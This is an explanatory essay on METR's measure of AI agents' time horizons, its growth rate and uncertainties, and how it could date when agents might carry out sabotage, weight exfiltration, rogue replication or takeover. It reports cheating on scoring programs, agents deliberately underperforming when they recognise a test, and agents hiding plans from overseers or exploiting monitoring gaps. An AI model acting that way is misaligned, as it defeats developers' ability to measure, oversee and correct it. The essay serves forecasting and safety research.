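# Using task-horizon growth to forecast when AI agents could carry out harmful plans

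## What is an AI agent's time horizon, and how is it measured?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, researchers expect it to succeed half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. METR, a non-profit institute that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Because this growth has been so regular, researchers could extrapolate it to estimate when agents will be able to do serious harm on their own.

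An AI agent, in this context, is a language model joined to a program called a scaffold, which lets the model act. The scaffold gives the model a task and some tools, typically a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or amount of text.

A harmful plan is a sequence of actions by an agent that would amount to sabotage, exfiltration, rogue replication or takeover. Sabotage is deliberately damaging the work, evaluations or safeguards of an organisation that uses the agent. Exfiltration is copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's control. Rogue replication occurs when agents acquire and keep the computing resources to run copies of themselves without human permission. Takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive power against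 the wishes of the people meant to oversee them.

These plans differ greatly in scale, but all of them take many steps, which is why a measure of task length looks relevant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language announcement of the work, similarly justifies measuring length on the grounds that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out any single step. However, the tasks behind the measure are mostly routine software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work, so any conclusion about harmful plans is an inference from performance on those tasks.

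### The tasks and the people who timed them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the announcement, uses 170 tasks from three sets.

The shortest tasks come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one, the agent must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote this set because early models such as GPT-2 failed everything longer, so the trend could not have reached back to 2019 without it. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers the middle and much of the upper range, with 97 tasks lasting from one minute to about thirty hours. A typical one, at 56 minutes, is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. RE-Bench adds seven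 problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. In one, the agent must write fast graphics-processor code to compute running totals over a very long list of numbers.

For most tasks, METR then measured how long a skilled person takes, known as the human baseline. It hired contractors with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and had them work on the HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other contractors' times. A task's time rating is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For RE-Bench, contractors instead had a fixed eight hours, and their average score became the score an agent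 had to reach. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks, using a web application precise enough for tasks of a few seconds. In total, the team collected over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. It had no usable timing for 21 HCAST tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and leaving out the failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, who could be paid for up to eight hours on a task, the contractors' "time horizon" was about 1.5 hours. The researchers consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to something easier.

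The critic Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, concedes in a later note for METR that the tasks with baselines have only a few each, but adds that random error in the timings barely changed the results when the team simulated it. A bias that multiplied every human time by the same factor would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every agent's horizon by that factor too. It would still make the horizons wrong, which matters to anyone comparing an agent's horizon with the length of a harmful plan.

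### From success rates to a horizon

The team ran each agent about eight times on each task and scored every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a run succeeded only if its score reached a threshold set to represent human performance, so partial progress on a hard problem usually counted as a failure. The team did not tailor any agent's prompts or tools to particular tasks, except for using a simpler set-up for the SWAA questions.

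Success fell steadily as the human time rose. To turn that pattern into one number per agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for modelling probabilities:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

$p$ is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, and $t$ is the human time for that task. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The fit estimates the other two quantities, $h$ and $\beta$, for each agent. $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When a task's human time equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. $\beta$ sets how sharply the predicted chance of success drops as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, the effect of a change in task length depends on the ratio between the two lengths. Going from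 one hour to two lowers the agent's predicted odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

Take an invented agent that completes 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. It is easiest to work in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the formula then becomes a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

At 15 minutes the odds of success are 3 to 1, and their logarithm is about 1.10. At 240 minutes the odds are 1 to 3, and their logarithm is about −1.10. The line crosses zero halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at $\sqrt{15 \times 240} = 60$ minutes, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The slope is the total drop of 2.20 divided by $\ln(240/15) = 2.77$, which gives $\beta \approx 0.79$. For an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39. Dividing by $\beta$ gives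 $\ln h - \ln t \approx 1.75$, so $h$ is nearly six times $t$, and this agent's 80% horizon is about ten minutes.

With real data, the fit picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the successes and failures across many tasks, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. The gap in the example is realistic. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both figures come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they are less independent than they look. Kwa points out in his note for METR that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve has become flatter.

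The curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a relationship that didn't have to be linear. The result was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The human timings may partly explain the flat stretch. When METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The flat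 stretch matters little for harmful plans unless they are very short.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the institute posts new measurements, the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon reflects both differences between tasks and varying results on the same task. For example, an agent built on GPT-5 has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not imply that an agent will complete any particular task if given more attempts.

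### The 2025 result

The team then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a plot means exponential growth. In the March 2025 version, the doubling time was 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. The revised version added newer models, including OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and the doubling time fell slightly to 207 days. The earliest model on the line, GPT-2, was released in 2019 and had a horizon of two seconds.

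The seven-month doubling time is best treated as a starting estimate from 2025. With a larger task suite, METR (2026) found almost the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, but only 89 days since 2024.

Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend line to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. In the revised version, the central estimate is mid-2029. If growth keeps to the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, about half the probability falls in late 2026 or 2027. They chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at things like writing large applications or founding companies. A month is also roughly when a new employee starts to be useful, so an agent with that horizon might be able to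 learn its surroundings as an employee does.

The forecast covers software tasks, and its range reflects only measurement noise and choices of method. It excludes possible future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty. Their only claim about harm is that they cannot rule out that a system with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, could cause catastrophic harm. They did not estimate how long any harmful plan would take.

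### Two common misreadings

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using human hours as the unit. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go that a person would build up in stages. If an agent completed a plan that would take a person a week, it could therefore finish in much less than a week, leaving people less time to notice.

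An agent that works for a long time does not necessarily have a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A task that requires a long horizon cannot be split so easily. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Likewise, the total hours in a harmful plan overstate the horizon an agent needs to carry it out if much of the work divides into independent pieces.

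The human times also come from skilled contractors who were new to each task, rather than from experts on the project in question. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. To compare the two groups, METR had both outside contractors and the people who maintained its code try to fix a few real issues from its own repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, a missing folder that made a program crash, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

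Three models then attempted the same issues, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The simplest issue for the maintainers was to add comments to ten files. One maintainer did it in under five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 or so runs. The experiment was tiny and the models are now old, so the ratio could well be different elsewhere. But it suggests that anyone estimating the length of a harmful plan has to specify whose hours they are counting. If the same ratio held, a plan that an engineer inside an AI company could carry out in one eight-hour day would be a task of one to nearly four working weeks on METR's scale.

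## How fast is the time horizon growing, and how firm is the trend?

The time horizon of the best AI agents has doubled about every three to four months since 2024, roughly twice as fast as METR's 2025 paper found for the period since 2019. This growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one recent model, because many measurement errors change every horizon by a similar factor and leave the doubling time almost unchanged. It is much less clear whether the growth will stay steady, because the measurements so far are consistent with a doubling time that is constant, getting shorter, or getting longer.

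METR has used three versions of its task suite. The 2025 results come from the first, TH1.0. In January 2026 METR moved to TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including more long ones. TH2 followed in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

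The table lists the main results since mid-2025. The TH2 values come second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information.

| Date | Model or change | 50% time horizon | Doubling time or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 on TH1.0 | 2 h 17 min | |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
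| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min, as corrected in March | Confidence interval of 5 to 66 h |
| March 2026 | Correction to the fitting method | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Smaller effect on earlier models |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) on TH1.1 | At least 16 h | METR calls values above 16 h unreliable |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
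| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra on TH2 | About one working week | 3.6 months |

The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models released since 2024. This difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the two suites contain different tasks, and changing the suite alone can greatly change a model's measured horizon. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-5's horizon as about three hours, up from 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1.0.

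### How uncertain are the horizons themselves?

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, so few tasks were left to show where it starts to fail. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for this model runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings, which equals about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

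TH1.1 has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Even so, TH1.1 improved on the old suite by reducing the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Narrowing the range would take more tasks, because running the models again on the same ones adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent. But adding long tasks means timing people on them, and two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than METR collected for its entire 2025 paper.

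Choices in the analysis also affect the horizon estimates. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry explains the correction listed in the table. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too high.

Barry then tried other reasonable methods, mostly on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of the suite. In one experiment, he changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on trivial tasks make the logistic curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

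Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, cutting the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

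The human times are also noisy. By Barry's estimate, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest ratings probably include many that are rated too long, just as the highest scores on a test include some lucky ones. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

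Most of these changes lower the recent 50% horizons, and most leave them within METR's published intervals. So the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low for this suite. If the true horizon were 7 hours, as estimated from the private tasks, the published figure would be too high by about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of growth at the recent pace.

Witkin's objection to the choice of people is strongest for these long tasks. METR replies that the contractors are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That addresses the worry that they were unqualified, but it doesn't show that they are typical. A bias that grew with task length would distort the doubling time, though a constant one would not. Most of the longest tasks have no measured human time that could reveal such a bias.

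### How does cheating change the result?

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it using language models and keyword searches. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change scores where necessary.

METR's June 2026 time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A treatment in between gave 71 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is a wider range than the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

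Counting a cheated run as a failure makes the model's time horizon too short if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a long task it never did. The choice matters for forecasting harmful plans because finding a flaw in a scoring program is a useful skill for sabotage but doesn't prove that an agent could sustain weeks of engineering.

### Why is the growth rate firmer than the level?

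If the estimates of how long tasks take humans are all wrong by the same factor, the forecast date for reaching a given horizon shifts by a fixed amount, however far ahead that date is. An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more the further one extrapolates.

A reanalysis of METR's data from November 2026 estimated how uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the results. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of that size in the horizon equals 1.2 doublings, or between four and five months of growth at the recent pace.

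The estimated doubling time changes because some errors affect recent models more than old ones. Suppose overrated long tasks have inflated the newest horizons, so that the true values are 30% lower, but have not affected the 2024 horizons. Correcting the error removes half a doubling. An 89-day doubling time gives about eight doublings in two years, so the corrected doubling time would be about 95 days.

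The choice of starting date makes a much bigger difference. Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubles every 196 days, which multiplies it by 3.6 in a year. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which multiplies it by 7, and since 2024 it is 89 days, which multiplies it by 17. The 3.6-month doubling time reported for TH2 multiplies it by 10. METR also says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite. It did not re-estimate any model from before 2023 for TH1.1, so it could not compare the two suites' growth rates over the full period.

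The record of models also has gaps. An evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, and METR warns that it does not test every notable release. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Because there are so few frontier models, leaving one out can change a trend fitted to only a year or two of data.

#### Could the logistic curve create the trend?

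Another objection is that the exponential growth comes from the curve METR fits to its data. Suppose that every model has the same slope $\beta$, and let $\alpha$ stand for a model's ability. The fitted curve is then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the human time. At the 50% horizon $h$ the left side is zero, so

$$h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

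The horizon doubles each time ability $\alpha$ rises by $\beta$, so if ability rises by the same amount each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

METR's published fits give each model its own slope. When Barry imposed a shared slope as a test, the curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative he tried, so a shared slope looks like a reasonable description of the data. Nguyen and Fithian emphasise that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, and they do not dispute that the growth is exponential. The curve determines how an increase in ability translates into hours, but it cannot make ability rise steadily from one release to the next.

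The objection still partly holds, because a given gain in ability may not lengthen the horizon by the same factor everywhere. On the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can double the horizon several times. Lee lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, at 40, so most of the apparent growth between those two models falls in the range where a doubling reflects the least gain in ability.

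Nguyen and Fithian also put METR's published horizons on the same scale as their own estimates of each model's ability. The two were almost identical ($R^2$ = 0.996), and METR's horizons matched the ability estimates more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated with their improved curve did. METR's straight line may therefore reflect general ability on these tasks better than it reflects the number of hours a model can handle. Horizons and ability would diverge if tasks longer than 30 hours contained another flat stretch, where horizons would jump with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where horizons would stall while ability kept rising. Many harmful plans could take more than 30 hours, and TH1.1 has no tasks that long.

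*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, similarly treats the logistic curve as a convenience and the resulting horizons as benchmark-specific summaries. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further. He argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is a serious problem for reading the chart as a graph of intelligence, but a smaller one for forecasting harmful plans, which needs only a reliable link between the length of a task and an agent's chance of completing it.

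#### Is growth as fast on real work?

OpenAI's internal records provide a rough check on the trend from outside METR's suite. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

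I estimated the 50% horizon for each month by drawing a logistic curve through its two figures, placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range. The horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. This estimate is crude because each curve has only two points, but it is not far from METR's recent rates, even though the horizons are many times shorter than METR's.

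Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a different conclusion from OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The same crude curves support his argument, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Success rates improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve but barely moved its upper end. The 80% figures are weaker evidence than the 50% figures because they lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they are a reason not to assume that horizons at every success rate double at the same pace. The slower growth would be the relevant rate for a harmful plan that needs high reliability.

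### Is growth steady, speeding up or slowing down?

METR fits an exponential because it described the 2019 to March 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowing so far. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

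These are sensible reasons for using an exponential as the default, but growth could still speed up or slow down. If the doubling time is now four months and stays there, the horizon grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows about 10-fold in one year and over 400-fold in two. If each takes 10% longer, it grows about 7-fold in one year and 30-fold in two.

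After a year, the accelerating and slowing cases differ by a factor of about 1.6. Barry estimates that the choice of tasks alone makes a single model's time horizon uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so one new measurement could not distinguish the two cases. After two years they differ by a factor of more than 13, but by then the outcome being forecast is already known. In a February 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss argued more generally that METR's data cannot distinguish between trajectories.

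In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was measured at twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact because the confidence interval was so wide. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise finds no clear break from the existing trend. It places Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success, though well within the confidence interval, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%.

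Todd describes a theoretical case for acceleration. An agent that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. Going from one month to two might then require less new skill than going from one hour to two, so each doubling would come sooner than the last. Limits on money and computing power could instead slow the trend. Part of the recent growth came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on it cannot keep growing as fast once it makes up a large share of total spending.

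Growth sped up around 2024. The research institute Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. It found none on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, although there was too little early data for a strong test. The pace may have changed only once, perhaps because of the arrival of models trained to reason at length, in which case the doubling time would be constant again at a lower value. If growth is still accelerating, the doubling time would keep shrinking. Both would produce a steeper line after 2024, so the steeper line alone does not favour either explanation.

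### What does the acceleration at Anthropic imply?

Some of the strongest evidence against a constant doubling time comes from internal data at Anthropic, which METR examined between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report in Spanish, gives the main results. On the index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was a factor of about two, and it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

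The index combines many benchmarks and isn't measured in human time, so the result does not translate directly into a time horizon. Todd observes that the index and the time horizon correlate fairly well. If each extra point on the index multiplied the horizon by a fixed amount, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would shorten the doubling time from METR's 89 days to 47 days, with a range of 32 to 59 days from the confidence interval.

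The 3.6 months reported for TH2 is more than twice that. This may be because METR's November update covers public models, whereas the assessment at Anthropic included models the company had not released. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that there were three of these, all better than any the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same distinction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, which he thinks made that reading untenable. Another possible explanation for the gap is that the index and the time horizon stop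 moving together on very long tasks.

According to Infobae, METR itself cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Outsiders cannot examine the case properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

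METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls that number very uncertain, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power is not responsible. The doubling time should keep shrinking if better models continue to speed up the arrival of the next ones, but growth could settle at a new steady pace if the gain from AI assistance levels off. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

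A constant doubling time is therefore a reasonable central assumption only for short forecasts, and forecasters should also work out what happens if the doubling time halves. Forecasts based on METR's public chart could also give dates that are too late, because a developer's unreleased agents could reach a given horizon before any model on the chart. Those agents are among the best placed to sabotage the developer's work or copy themselves out of its control.

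## How does one turn the trend into a date for a harmful plan?

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster estimates how many hours a harmful plan would take a skilled person, counts the doublings needed to get from the current time horizon to that length, and multiplies that number by the doubling time. In autumn 2026 the best public agent had a 50% horizon of about one working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month around April 2027 and one working year around May 2028. These dates are for test tasks, mostly in software, and apply to sabotage or takeover only if several further assumptions hold.

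### What does the argument assume?

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. A harmful plan has a length, in hours of skilled human work.
2. The time horizon on test tasks measures the ability that the plan needs.
3. The horizon will keep growing at a rate that forecasters can estimate.
4. The success rate that defines the horizon is the right one for the plan.
5. Ability is all that is missing, so an agent that could carry out the plan would do so.

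If all five premises are true, agents will carry out the plan at about the time the horizon reaches the plan's length. A new record horizon supports only the premise about growth. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) use METR's trend in a similar argument about whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. They split the argument into links that can fail separately and list what evidence would count against each.

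The length of a harmful plan is harder to determine than the length of a test task. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that last months involve other people. A three-year horizon could therefore mean either that the agent can replace a person on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so its data cannot be used to tell which meaning is right. An agent hiding its plan from its overseers would get no helpful feedback from them, so the second meaning seems the relevant one.

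The premises about ability and success rate come from the definition of a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian state explicitly that a horizon is defined only for a chosen success rate and distribution of tasks. Applying METR's figure to a harmful plan assumes that the plan is about as hard for the agent as a typical METR task of the same length.

This assumption is most plausible if agents mainly struggle to keep a long sequence of actions on course, as METR suggested in 2025. Progress on long software tasks should then carry over to other long tasks. The assumption is less plausible if a plan depends on a separate skill that the test tasks never require, such as deceiving a suspicious colleague. Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about catastrophic outcomes because its tasks are so unlike real work. That seems too strong for exfiltration, which consists largely of software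 and security work, but his objection is more convincing for takeover forecasts.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% success rate arbitrary and notes that there are no data for 95% or 99%. Kwa says that jobs where mistakes are costly and hard to detect are not worth automating below 98% reliability. Whether a harmful plan requires such high reliability depends largely on what happens after a failed attempt. An agent that can quietly try again needs much less reliability than one that humans would shut down after its first mistake.

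### Could an agent do it, and would it?

A time horizon describes what an agent can do when given a task and the tools to finish it. No one assigns the kind of harmful plan considered here. The agent would have to pursue it against its overseers' wishes, and it would need an opportunity, such as access to the model's weights or a gap in monitoring. An agent with a one-year horizon and no tendency to undermine its developer would not carry out the plan. The formula therefore estimates when lack of ability stops being a reason to feel safe. Estimating the probability of harm by that date also requires the chance that an agent tries and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

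Malo and colleagues found a similar gap in the software market. Agents' capacity to build software rose sharply from early 2025, but purchased software still gained share in US investment. In a separate survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. The analogy is loose, because people decide whether to use the ability there, but it shows that forecasts of ability and behaviour need separate evidence.

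An agent's choices can also distort the measurement of its abilities. METR's method assumes that agents try their best on the tests. If an agent recognised a test and deliberately did badly, its measured horizon would be too short and the forecast date too late.

### The case of loss of control

These premises bear on a major policy assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart is one of the report's key references. The report lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, separately from the risks of people misusing AI.

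Bengio and colleagues report that agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This is at least a threefold rise, which implies a doubling time of seven and a half months or less. At about the same time, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at over five hours. Much of the difference arises because the first figure requires reliable completion, while METR's requires only a 50% success rate. Starting a forecast from the half-hour figure instead of METR's adds more than three doublings before any given plan comes within reach, or about a year at the recent pace.

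They think progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030 because of data or energy shortages, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates AI research. They also describe current abilities as "jagged", meaning systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. One of their examples is trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. This weakness counts against a simple reading of the second premise, since an agent carrying out a long plan would have to recover from many errors.

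Bengio and colleagues also find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Together, these findings make a reasonable case for preparing for loss of control, but they don't provide a date because they don't establish the growth rate or measure the length of any plan.

### The waiting-time formula

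If the horizon grows exponentially, the waiting time is

$$W = D \log_2\frac{L}{H}$$

where $D$ is the doubling time, $L$ is the plan length and $H$ is the present horizon. The logarithm counts how many times $H$ must double to reach $L$.

METR's lower bound for the task horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month about 12 months later and a working year about 25 months later.

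The TH2 result for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a better starting value, at about one working week (40 hours). The table adds a third starting point, the rough 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks in October, with its five-month doubling time.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait until one working month | Wait until one working year |
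|---|---|---|---|
| 16 h, March 2026 | 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 16 h, March 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months (March 2027) | 25 months (April 2028) |
| 40 h, September 2026 | 7 months | 14 months (November 2027) | 40 months (January 2030) |
| 40 h, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months (April 2027) | 20 months (May 2028) |
| 2.2 h on OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 5 months | 31 months (May 2029) | 49 months (November 2030) |

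At the fast pace, starting from the newer measurement shortens the wait but barely changes the date, because the horizon grew between March and September about as much as the trend predicted. The choice of tasks matters far more, since starting from OpenAI's own work instead of METR's suite moves the one-month date back by about two years.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January 2026 update, extrapolates a 3.5-month doubling time to horizons of about six months by early 2028. The formula gives the same date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and reaching 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work) would take 7.6 doublings, or about 26 months.

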